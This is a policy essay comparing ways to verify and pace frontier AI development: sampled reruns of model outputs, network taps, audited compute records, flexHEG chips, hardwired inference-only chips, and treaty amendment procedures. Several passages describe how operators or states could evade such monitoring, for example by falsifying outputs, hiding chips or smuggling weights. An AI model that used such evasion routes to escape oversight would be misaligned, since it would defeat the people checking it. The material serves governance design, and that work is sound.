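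Political attention is harder to expand than the number of engineers. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed letting governments block the training or release of models that pose unacceptable risks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepts that power but would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. The two approaches need different evidence, so if a legislature passes one pacing law and then moves on, that law will largely determine which tools get funded for years.

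### Checks that data centres run only approved models

An inference-only check should show that a data centre's chips only run models on an agreed list. The operator gives inspectors each approved model, or a cryptographic commitment to it, and declares which model answered each request. A network tap records requests and answers. The inspectors rerun a random sample of the requests on secured servers with the declared model and compare the results with the recorded answers.

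Checking a language model's answer by rerunning the model takes less computation than writing the answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs another pass through the model, but a checker who already has the whole answer can process it in a single pass. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking AI services that run on many independent computers, uses this shortcut to keep verification to a small fraction of the computation in the original run. Inspectors can save more by rerunning only a sample of answers. If they rerun one answer in 1,000, an operator who falsifies 100 answers has about a 10% chance of getting caught, but one who falsifies 5,000 has a chance above 99%.

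Inspectors could instead ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that the chips ran the approved model without revealing anything else. Inspectors would then not need to rerun anything, but such proofs currently take far too much computation for large models.

Chips can return correct answers and still do hidden work, so inspectors also have to limit that work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists several ways to do this, any one of which would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. One is to repeat the memory wiping described earlier every few minutes. Another is to rerun so many of the answers that less than 0.01% of their capacity remains for hidden messages. A site that sends out a terabyte of answers a day could then smuggle out at most 100 megabytes a day, and at that rate a terabyte-sized model would take about 27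 years.

The same essay estimates that such measures might take about a year to implement. A developer might then need at least another year to invent training methods that get around them, and governments could use that year to improve the checks. The estimate for wiping looks optimistic, because Amodo's method would take 43 minutes to wipe a single tray of servers, even without its disks.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, puts inference-only checks before checks on training. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the plan has the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. *How to pace the US frontier*, the project's separate proposal for the United States, suggests starting with a temporary pause in which companies use all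 their compute for inference until other measures allow training to resume.

There is a strong economic argument for building inference-only checks first. David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, makes it in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). Like IFP, he expects that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres. With inference-only checks, the data centres could reopen and companies could keep serving customers during the pause.

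*Notes on software based compute usage verification*, an essay from December 2025, doubts that this requires new cryptography. It proposes putting the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would together set up each one as an inference server. This would work only for chips that both countries agreed to move, and companies would resist sending hundreds of thousands of them abroad. But for a modest shared facility, it is much simpler than a proof system and would free cryptographers for other work.

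Any inference-only check is useful only if the danger lies in new models and governments want almost all training to stop. If they want training to slow down instead, the check can't help, because it treats all training as a violation. If the danger comes from how people use approved models, the check would confirm that the chips ran the right model while the harm continued. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the effect of extra inference on governance depends on whether it serves customers or forms part of a company's internal training programme. Sampled reruns would pass both a model writing answers for a customer and one writing training material for its successor, because both are doing inference, so inspectors would also have to know where the output went.

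These limits give some support to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. In December, as interest in inference-only checks was growing among verification researchers, she warned against putting all or most technical and political bets on them. She does not call these checks useless, and she does not argue for stopping work on them or switching straight to training checks. Her warning is strongest for political bets, because a government that has told its voters that all training will stop can't easily change to a treaty that allows some of it, while an engineer can adapt an inference tap to training.

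### Checks on training itself

Checks on training verify that a run follows agreed restrictions, such as a limit on its FLOP. Lui considers these checks arguably more demanding than checks on inference, but they would allow some training to continue. Daley describes a demanding version, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of compute and forbid any such run that was undeclared or unmonitored.

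After the declaration, the developer would train as usual but save snapshots of the model at regular intervals, with commitments to the code and data behind each stage. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stages on secured servers, starting each from its saved snapshot and checking that it leads to the next one. They would also have to account for the rest of the site's compute, as in the earlier example of a rule against runs above X.

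Inspectors have no shortcut for repeating a stage of training like the one they have for checking answers. Rerunning 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run takes 10^24 FLOP, or about 29 days on 1,000 of the illustrative chips used earlier. Inspectors would also need access to the developer's training data and methods, which companies guard closely. Checking answers reveals much less, because many people outside the company have already seen them.

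Training across several sites is also a problem, because inspectors can't be sure that data leaving one building isn't going to unmonitored chips. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* thought a rule might have to forbid such training. The commenter also suggested allowing it by monitoring every site in the run and requiring the hash of whatever leaves one site to match the hash of what arrives at another.

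Daley's concern about exposing secrets applies strongly here. Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which each country gets warning of the other's large runs and neither has to stop. This is worth less than a limit, but it is easier to accept if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects to gain a lasting lead by surprising the other.

Training checks rely on the assumption that dangerous ability comes from large runs which inspectors can identify. *Beyond Training* illustrates how heavy inference can undermine limits on training compute. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons for longer. A treaty limit between those two figures would allow the second system. Inspectors would have spent years on a method that correctly certified runs as under the limit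 but missed the dangerous ability, though their experience of rerunning secret work would still be useful.

If governments instead choose a complete pause, they won't need training checks until it ends. Without checks at that point, they could only extend the pause or return to unchecked training. This affects the order of work in Plan A, because a pause may not last as long as its designers hope. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute keeps growing while both sides comply, so a country that cheats later in the pause can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Suppose a country can always hide 1% of its chips, and its total stock doubles each year. A secret run that would take twelve months at the start of the pause would take three months if it started two years later.

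In that paper's model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation supportable until month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation unsupportable from the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. The figures depend on the paper's assumptions about costs and growth, but leaving training checks until late in the pause risks not having them when the pause breaks down. The result is also a reason to work on making monitoring cheaper, which gets less attention than making it more accurate.

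### Audited records of how companies use compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. A company could then credibly show, for example, that it spends no more than 20% of its compute on making models more capable.

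Two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Dean and Larsen, worked out the procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). It begins with a database of everything a company's chips do, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records who started the job, on which chips and when. Inference entries also record which model ran and whether the output feeds into training. Research entries include the code, the data, and links to any AI agents that started the job or were started by it.

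The company then converts the hours of different chips into a common unit and sorts the work into categories. Capabilities work, such as experiments on algorithms, data preparation and training, includes anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define precisely and suggest using both AI and people to classify the work. The company also estimates how many chips stood idle.

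Next it publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 projects that it has classed as non-capabilities work. It picks these projects at random, weighted by compute. If 10% of the compute in that class really belongs to capabilities work, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the share is only 2%, the chance is about 45% for one sample and about 91% over four successive samples. This helps only if a reader can tell from the description that the company misclassified the project.

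Finally, a third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through channels where they face penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial reports or direct regulation. They expect legal liability to make boards investigate their own companies more carefully.

Their example of a company that isn't slowing down uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. It uses another 2% to serve customers and also trains on the output, so capabilities work takes 66% in all. In their example of pacing, the capabilities share falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

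Dean and Larsen argue that error could be held to about 6% even if companies have strong reasons to cheat. They base this estimate on reasoning rather than a trial. It assumes that auditors add further measures to the procedure described above, which Dean and Larsen consider too weak on its own to verify a slowdown. The accuracy of any such estimate also depends on the database including all the relevant compute, on a fair conversion between types of chip, and on the company and the auditor agreeing on what counts as capabilities work. If they disagree, the percentage could be misleading even if the compute is counted exactly.

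Whether a 6% margin is good enough depends on the rule. Suppose it means six percentage points of a company's total compute. A company that reports 20% for capabilities work might actually be using 26%, which is still far below the 66% in the example without pacing. Under a stricter cap of 10%, the true figure could be 16%, or 60% more than the rule allows. The margin is much too wide for a limit on single training runs. If the company had 500,000 of the illustrative chips, 6% would be 30,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in about 96 days or a 10^24 FLOP run in under a day.

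Lifland thinks nearly every pacing plan short of switching the chips off needs records like these. Any rule can fail if auditors believe a false account of the compute they can see, or if there is compute they can't see. If a law forbade a company from using a new model internally for the model's first two months, an auditor checking compliance would have to know which model every internal job runs and be sure the list of jobs is complete.

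He also argues that delaying only training runs leaves a "software overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company applies them all at once when training resumes. The unused methods could also leak to others, including China. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, and a law delays a company's next run by two years without slowing its research. With the same chips, that run would match one that used nine times as much compute before the delay. A cap on research compute also slows the search for better methods.

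Relying on audited records means assuming that compute limits AI research, so that a smaller share of it means slower progress. Better algorithms weaken this link, because a company that keeps its share at 20% for two years can do more with it by the end. A lower cap could compensate, and even if governments gave up on caps, they would still have a database of what companies had done. Mistakes would therefore do less harm than with a chip feature or a treaty limit. The main harms would be paperwork and too much trust in a percentage. Lifland rates his confidence as medium. The proposal is easiest to apply to American companies under American law, since Beijing would have little reason to accept an auditor hired by a rival company.

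### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed using chip design to pause the training of frontier AI models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. The United States and China, and preferably other countries, would stop producing chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but omit or restrict the operations used in training. Designers could also limit these chips to running models that had passed a safety standard.

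Governments would meanwhile have to find and register most existing chips that can train models, and for the plan's first years they would need to check that those chips were used only for inference. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and a colleague write that states would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Scientists could still train models in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would declare all their work and open it to inspection.

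Some chips of this type already exist. *Hardwired*, an article on the Toronto startup Taalas, describes a card that has one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, etched permanently into its circuits. The company claims the card writes about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody has published independent tests. The chip can't run a different model, although it has a little memory for adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour. Chips like this are a poor investment while companies replace their models every few months, but they would be a better one during a pause.

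The plan relies on there being few companies that can make advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use and that TSMC in Taiwan dominates the final packaging. It concludes that governments could track production, or in the worst case halt it, and that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. Barnett agrees that tracking new production is much easier than tracking chips already sold. He also describes a speculative risk that a new manufacturing method might remove the need for giant factories, and he thinks governments would then find it difficult to regain control.

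Fithian argues that cheating would have to be huge to advance the frontier, and so would be very hard to disguise as some other activity. He says that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

How long this remains true depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, as the researchers acknowledge when they say the pause could last a decade or more. If matching Astra takes 100,000 chips running for five months today, and that requirement falls threefold each year, a cheat could do it in the same time with about 410 chips after five years and two after ten. If the pause slows research so that the requirement falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the cheat would need about 13,000 chips after five years and 1,700 after ten. A model with ten times Astra's effective compute would take ten times as many chips.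 A ten-year pause is plausible if efficiency gains slow sharply, but at the faster rate inspectors probably could not enforce it for that long.

The hardwired pause uses lock-in deliberately. If states stop making training-capable chips and each chip lasts five years, almost none will still work five years later, even if no one collects them. A government that changed its mind in the seventh year would have to restart production, which would give its rival time to notice. Companies that had invested in model-specific chips would want the pause to continue, and so would the developers of the approved models, who would face no new competitors. The researchers list this last effect as a danger and want regulation to prevent developers from exploiting their position.

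The pause also addresses the shrinking time that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes, because the stock of chips that a cheat could train on would fall instead of growing. However, deliberate lock-in makes a mistake more harmful. In the model of building early, governments that can't drop a tool have k = 1. With the earlier illustrative numbers, such a tool is worth building only if it has at least a 65% chance of fitting, compared with 36% at k = 0.25. Supporters can answer that a pause is worth more if neither side can quickly abandon it. If that doubles G from 40 to 80, the required chance of fit falls to 46%.

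Fithian and his colleagues think a pause would be sustainable but leave policymakers to decide whether it is desirable. They warn that states may lack the patience for it and that it might not last without a thorough census of existing chips. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

### AI research by many agents

All these proposals have to deal with the possibility that AI systems will do much of the research that improves AI. The July letter that asked for tools to pace AI development was about this possibility, and over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to IFP. In the FLOP threshold example, 10,000 chips ran copies of a model as research agents that work on their own for long periods, and none of their experiments was large enough to need a report.

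An inference-only check would allow most of this work, because it permits running an approved model. It would still stop the agents from training even small models on monitored chips, but they could continue to design algorithms, test them on a few unmonitored chips, and write software that gets more out of existing models. The checks are also likely to become ineffective fastest in this case. The estimate that a developer would need at least a year to get around them excludes the possibility that AI rapidly speeds up the research.

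Training checks do worst here if the rule covers only single runs. If the rule added runs together, inspectors would have to decide which experiments belonged to the same project, which is close to the classification problem that already arises with audited records.

Audited records are the best match because they count the chip-hours of the agents and of every experiment, whatever its size, and trace each job to the agent that launched it. The 10,000 chips running research agents in the earlier example would appear as capabilities work even if no experiment reached a threshold. The agents' purpose would probably be the hardest thing to establish from the records. An agent that studies why a model fails may be doing safety research, improving the next model, or both, and a company that ran a million agents could not have a person classify each one.

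Holliday expects a hardwired pause to make self-improvement through training infeasible, because agents could not train new models at scale. But inference-only chips are designed to run existing models quickly and cheaply. If Taalas's claims hold for larger models, the world could run many more agents than it can now, and those agents could spend ten years improving algorithms on paper. The software overhang would then be at its largest when the pause ended. If the approved models were capable enough to be dangerous in large numbers, the pause would have made them more plentiful.

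Lifland's modelling gives a rough idea of how much the choice of rule matters. His group estimates that delaying a large pre-training run by six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Amodei's alternative is a waiting period, during which a company can't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In Lifland's model, if companies waited 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If that continued throughout, the modelled delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

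These figures are medians of wide ranges. They come from a group that favours slowing research, and they assume that research by AI will drive most future progress. Under that assumption, a tool that only catches large training runs is a poor first choice. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors need to know which model each internal job uses. The sampled reruns developed for inference-only checks would help show this, and company records would show whether the job was research. Engineers working on these two tools would therefore help each other more than they competed.

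Existing law offers little help with internal use. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo's finding that the EU's AI Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would apply to inference.

Human inspectors might be able to verify what devices can't. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. Supporters of the proposal argue that states could do this now if they had the will, without waiting years for tools that protect secrets. An inspector who reads a team's messages could learn that agents are doing its research, which a power meter wouldn't show. The drawback is the exposure Daley warns about, since the inspectors would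 see nearly everything a rival wants to know. Governments that want limits but refuse such access would need most of the tools in this section, while those frightened enough to accept it might not.

### What every tool needs, and what it costs to choose wrongly

None of the four proposals works without a good count of the world's AI chips. The hardwired pause needs a count of the old chips, training checks need to rule out hidden sites, and both inference-only checks and company records depend on accounting for all the compute. Work on a chip register therefore helps all four. But this work is easy to neglect because it mostly involves going through sales records, visiting sites and arguing with cloud companies, and it gives engineers less to invent.

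Besides the register, there is a fairly strong case for starting company records now, because they are easy to correct and suit research by agents better than the alternatives do. Sampled reruns are a good use of the specialists' time, since inspectors could use them under several kinds of rule. Governments need the most confidence about where the danger lies before committing to a hardwired pause, and they can postpone that commitment while others do the preparatory work. The dates below combine published estimates with rough judgement.

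| Tool | What it assumes | Earliest use | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only checks | New models are the main danger, and governments will stop nearly all training | About a year after governments commit to the measures | Moderate: no way to let some training resume, though the reruns remain useful |
| Training checks | Dangerous ability comes from large runs that inspectors can identify | Several years for a full system between rivals | High: years of scarce expert time, and false assurance about small runs |
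| Audited compute records | Compute limits AI research, and auditors can tell capabilities work from other work | Months for first company reports, longer for robust audits | Low: paperwork and a misleading percentage, but the records survive |
| Hardwired pause | Training stays the main danger for about ten years and still needs many chips | Production could stop soon after an agreement, but replacing old chips takes about five years | Very high: few chips left for useful training, and cheap capacity for dangerous use of existing models |

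## Designing early tools so that they can be changed

Building the wrong tool first does less harm if governments can easily change it later. In the model of building early, k is the chance that governments use a tool even though it doesn't fit, and it is lower for a tool they can alter or drop. The design of a device, the wording of a rule and the timing of funding can all lower k. Each has drawbacks, mainly because anyone who can improve a check can usually weaken it too.

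### Fixed recorders, changeable tests

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that records evidence in one place and evaluates it in another. The network taps described earlier hash the traffic in and out of a group of AI servers and send the inspectors only the hashes. A tap's circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it, and it can't distinguish a chatbot's answer from a software update. A fibre splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out. The operator stores the original data and calculates the same hashes to check that the tap hasn't leaked anything.

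Compliance is checked later, in a sealed room inside the operator's data centre. Inspectors choose hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data into the room. At least three sets of computers then work on it separately, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and tests whether the computation followed the rule. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

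If the rule changes, the inspectors can load new test software and leave the taps alone. They can also run the new software on old recordings, so a cheater has to fool tests that nobody has written yet. The same sample size works for a data centre of any size. If 3,000 random samples all pass, and the test never misses a violation, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the recorded work broke the rule.

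The recorder's design still reflects a guess about AI. It focuses on the text that goes into and out of models, because that text reveals most about what a computation was for. If models begin to reason or communicate in forms that people can't read, the recordings will be much harder to judge. Training also needs taps in different places, which new software would not provide. For inference, taps can surround groups of a few hundred chips, but for training they must surround a much larger cluster or sit on far faster internal cables.

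Exact reruns are another weak point. A commenter on the draft objected that a single update anywhere in an operator's software could change the results, so operators would have to freeze everything. After an exchange with the draft's author, the commenter accepted that inference is mostly repeatable but still thought the objection applied to training.

### Chips that accept new rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, put the changeable part inside the server. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor next to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. This guarantee processor has access to the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip. It could sign a statement such as "this model took less than X FLOP to train" without revealing the exact figure. If someone tries to open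 the case, the device erases its secret keys so that nobody can use them to sign false statements.

The processor can also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run past a FLOP limit. To change the limit, the governments in charge would sign a software update, and every device would have to install it. Each version of the rules might expire after three months, and a chip without the latest version would then stop working or allow only a basic set of uses.

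An update can change a rule within weeks, but getting the hardware into data centres takes years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Engineers could act sooner by attaching a separate device to existing chips or by changing the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chips. But attackers can sometimes get past firmware protection by disturbing a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature.

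An update also can't give the processor information that never reaches it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The processor runs the same computation whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

### Changing a technical rule without a new treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* gives members a slow way and a faster way to change the treaty. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, a majority of all members and no votes against, so one opponent can block it. It takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, and a delay in any one of those states holds it up for everybody.

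The faster procedure covers administrative and technical matters, including every change to the list of controlled chemicals. A state sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who evaluates it within 60 days. The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, makes a recommendation within 90 days. If it recommends adoption and no state objects in the next 90 days, the change passes without a vote and normally takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice. An unopposed change therefore takes about a year. If a state objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if there is no consensus. The drafters excluded some provisions from this procedure, such as the definitions for challenge inspections, which one state can demand in another.

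Members first used this procedure to change the list of chemicals in 2019. OPCW (2000) mentions an earlier change, to the rules on transfers of the toxin saxitoxin, that took effect in October 1999. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the list, in Salisbury, England. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals on 16 October 2018. The Council recommended this 90 days later, on 14 January 2019, but a state objected.

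Russia had also made a proposal. According to CBW Events (2019), Russia and Burundi each objected to one of the Council's two decisions on 9 April. Russia later suggested changes to its proposal, which the United States and Britain welcomed, and in November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. According to Costanzi Research, they would take effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. Without the objection, the new list could have applied about eight months earlier.

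That was quick for a treaty with 193 members but would be slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a FLOP limit that was right when the change was proposed would be about three times too high when an unopposed change took effect, and about six times too high after 600 days. States could propose a lower number in advance, but they would have to agree on a forecast.

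The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a more direct procedure for changing numbers. Its members can "adjust" the amounts and deadlines for substances already under control. A proposal requires six months' notice. Members try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can decide. The adjustment binds all members six months after formal notice, without ratification. Members first agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, so members don't have to wait for a crisis to consider a change.

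The parties to the Montreal Protocol can use an adjustment to tighten limits on substances the treaty already controls, but not to add a new substance. When they wanted to limit hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, they needed an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In an AI treaty, an adjustment procedure like theirs could lower a limit on training FLOP but could not replace it with a limit on research compute.

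| Method | What it can change | Who must agree | Time | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment (chemical weapons) | Almost anything | A majority, with no votes against, then ratification by all who voted for it | No limit | The old rule stays |
| Simplified procedure (chemical weapons) | Technical and administrative matters | Nobody objects, or the conference decides | About a year; 600 days in 2018–20 | The old rule stays |
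| Adjustment (ozone layer) | Amounts and dates for listed substances | Consensus, or a two-thirds majority with support from both groups | About a year from the proposal | The old rule stays |
| Sunset clause | Ends the rule | Everyone whose consent a renewal needs | Fixed in advance | The rule lapses |
| Scheduled review | Nothing by itself | Depends on the treaty | Fixed in advance | The old rule stays |

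A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it, so an outdated rule is unlikely to stay in force through neglect. But good rules can lapse too. If agreements come up for renewal every five years and each renewal has an 80% chance of success, only about half of them last beyond 15 years. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two countries used it in 2021, so keeping the treaty's checks past February 2026 would have taken a new agreement. A safer arrangement would let a rule's specific numbers or approved devices expire while inspectors keep their right of access.

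Reviews are safer but easier to ignore. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review it, but the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. Required reviews can also stop too early, as those in the Chip Security Act would after five years. National and EU rules can be changed faster; the European Commission, for example, can amend the EU's threshold. MIRI's draft treaty also has the fast procedure described earlier.

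### Paying in stages

Funders can also avoid commitment by releasing money in stages. Suppose a tool costs 10 units to develop, would be worth 40 if it worked, and has a one in four chance of working. Paying the full amount at once gains nothing on average, because 0.25 × 40 − 10 = 0. Now suppose the funder can first spend 1 of the 10 units on a prototype that shows whether the design works. The funder then pays the other 9 only if it does, so the expected gain is 0.25 × (40 − 9) − 1 = 6.75.

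Three rival prototypes would do better still if their chances of success were independent. At least one would work 58% of the time, and the expected gain would rise to 14.9. But if all three depended on the same untested part, they would succeed or fail together, and the gain would fall to 4.75, less than with one prototype. Rival prototypes are useful only if they could fail for different reasons, as a network tap and a guarantee processor could.

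The funder has to write down the conditions for stopping before the project has staff and supporters to defend it. One natural condition is a limit on cost. According to the system overview, operators and governments will probably want a retrofit to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Petrie and Aarne's rough limits for flexHEGs are 1–2% in ordinary use, 5% if regulations require them and 20% if senior leaders strongly support them. Tests can settle other questions early. Amodo is studying whether simple fibre splitters work at the speed of a data centre's internal cables. If they don't, a funder could abandon taps on those cables and keep the ones at the edge of the site. In another test, a hostile team could try to run undeclared work on monitored servers and get the results out.

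The system overview warns against "hedging too much" when time is short and argues for some strategic bets. This is a serious objection to developing many rival designs, because the field has about 50 specialists and three competing teams might all finish their prototypes late. Funders could limit competition to small prototypes and have teams share the parts that every design needs. Some duplication would still be useful, because the tap design relies on several devices, from separate suppliers, that check one another.

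### Why a state may prefer a tool that nobody can change

Changeable tools give power to whoever controls the changes. If a country's data centres run on chips that need a new signature every three months, a foreign government that can withhold the signature can shut those data centres down. Petrie and colleagues describe a general licence requirement of this kind as "effectively a remote off-switch". It works better than a command to stop, because an owner can block a command but can't forge a licence. A location rule could have the same effect if the government that runs the reference servers stopped responding to a rival's chips. A home government could also use licences against companies or researchers it disliked.

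*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes some ways states could abuse such a system. A group with enough votes could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign new ones and become the only one not bound by them. It might also refuse every update, so that its rivals' chips stopped working while its own continued, quickly concentrating power over AI. These warnings come from people who favour the technology, so they are unlikely to be exaggerated.

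Weakening a check is harder to notice than switching off a chip. In the tap design, someone could change a setting so that inspectors test 100 samples instead of 3,000. A clean result would then rule out only violations that make up more than about 3% of the work, instead of 0.1%, but the report could look the same. Someone could also hide a flaw in an update. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

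A fixed device leaves less room for this. A fibre splitter, for example, is two fused glass strands with no electronics, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. According to the system overview, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A state might therefore choose a crude sensor it fully understands over a better one that its rival can update.

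The main safeguard is to prevent anyone from changing the rules alone. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each update. In the tap design, the sealed room could likewise run new software only after both sides have signed it. For extra protection, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%.

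If renewing expired rules requires joint consent, one state could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the states extend the current rules. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, two states can threaten the third. A permanent set of basic permissions, such as running approved models, would limit the damage, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build at first, and any loophole in it would be difficult to close later. Joint consent also doesn't help when all the governments want a looser check and the public still believes in the old one.

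Letting chips report but not enforce limits the power more reliably. The worst a government can then do through the device is demand a report, which the owner can refuse. Aarne and Petrie's own model suggests that such an agreement would usually be more stable too. Suppose winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe for both sides. Breaking the agreement first is then worthwhile only if it gives a state more than about a 74% chance of winning, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1, the value of keeping the agreement. If the chips only report, the other side can respond as soon as it detects the breach. If they enforce, it first has to unlock its own chips, which gives the state that cheated a longer lead and so a better chance of winning.

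The model of building early can be used to roughly estimate the value of adaptability. With the earlier numbers, an adaptable design that lowers k from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the value of building now from 0 to 1.5. Suppose adaptability also creates a chance m that someone secretly weakens a tool that would have fitted, so that governments lose 60 instead of gaining 40. This lowers the expected value by 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 × m, or 10m, which cancels the benefit when m reaches 15%. Fixed recorders with changeable tests should have a lower m than enforcing chips, because tampering with the tests leaves the hashes intact for others to examine later.

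### One set of records, two rules

Suppose a treaty in 2027 bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors install taps at a site with 50,000 of the illustrative chips. Over 90 days, the site has 108 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The operator declares the following use.

| Use | Share of chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Small experiments | 8% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
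| Answers for customers | 62% | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Answers for the company's research agents | 15% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Idle | 5% | None |

The inspectors hardly need to sort this work. Even if all the computing capacity not used for customers' answers, including idle time, had secretly gone into one training run, the total would be only 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator would have to fake about 42% of the customers' answers to exceed the limit, and a small random sample would expose that.

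In 2029 the governments replace the limit with a rule that no company may spend more than 20% of its compute on AI research. The largest run and the experiments take 18%, so the site complies if the agents' answers count as ordinary inference. If they count as research, the total is 33% and it does not. Even without the agents, mislabelling just over 3% of the customers' answers could hide a breach.

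Much of the earlier work carries over. The taps, the hashes and the sealed room need no changes, and the inspectors keep their right of entry and their experience with sampling. The operator's logs of chips and hours still give the total, and the software that reruns answers still shows that a model produced them.

Inspectors will need a new test of what each answer was for. Text from a research agent may look much like text from a customer who writes software, so they will also need account records showing who asked and where the answer went. Nobody had a reason to collect these records under the FLOP limit. Commenters on the system overview also worried that automated inspectors would raise so many false alarms that people would start to ignore them. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, it will flag about three in a sample of 300 when all are honest, and about twelve when 3% are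 mislabelled and it catches them all. Inspectors could tell three flags from twelve, but a less accurate test would let the company explain the difference as noise. Installing flexHEGs instead would not avoid this work, because a flexHEG update could add up chip-hours by category but could not reveal who benefited from them.

Inspectors also have to cover more sites. A separate site with 5,000 chips could not reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, so the first treaty could reasonably ignore it. Under the new rule, using those chips only for research would raise a company's true share from 18% to about 25%. The governments also have to change the treaty text, because they are replacing the quantity it limits, and an adjustment procedure can only change the number.

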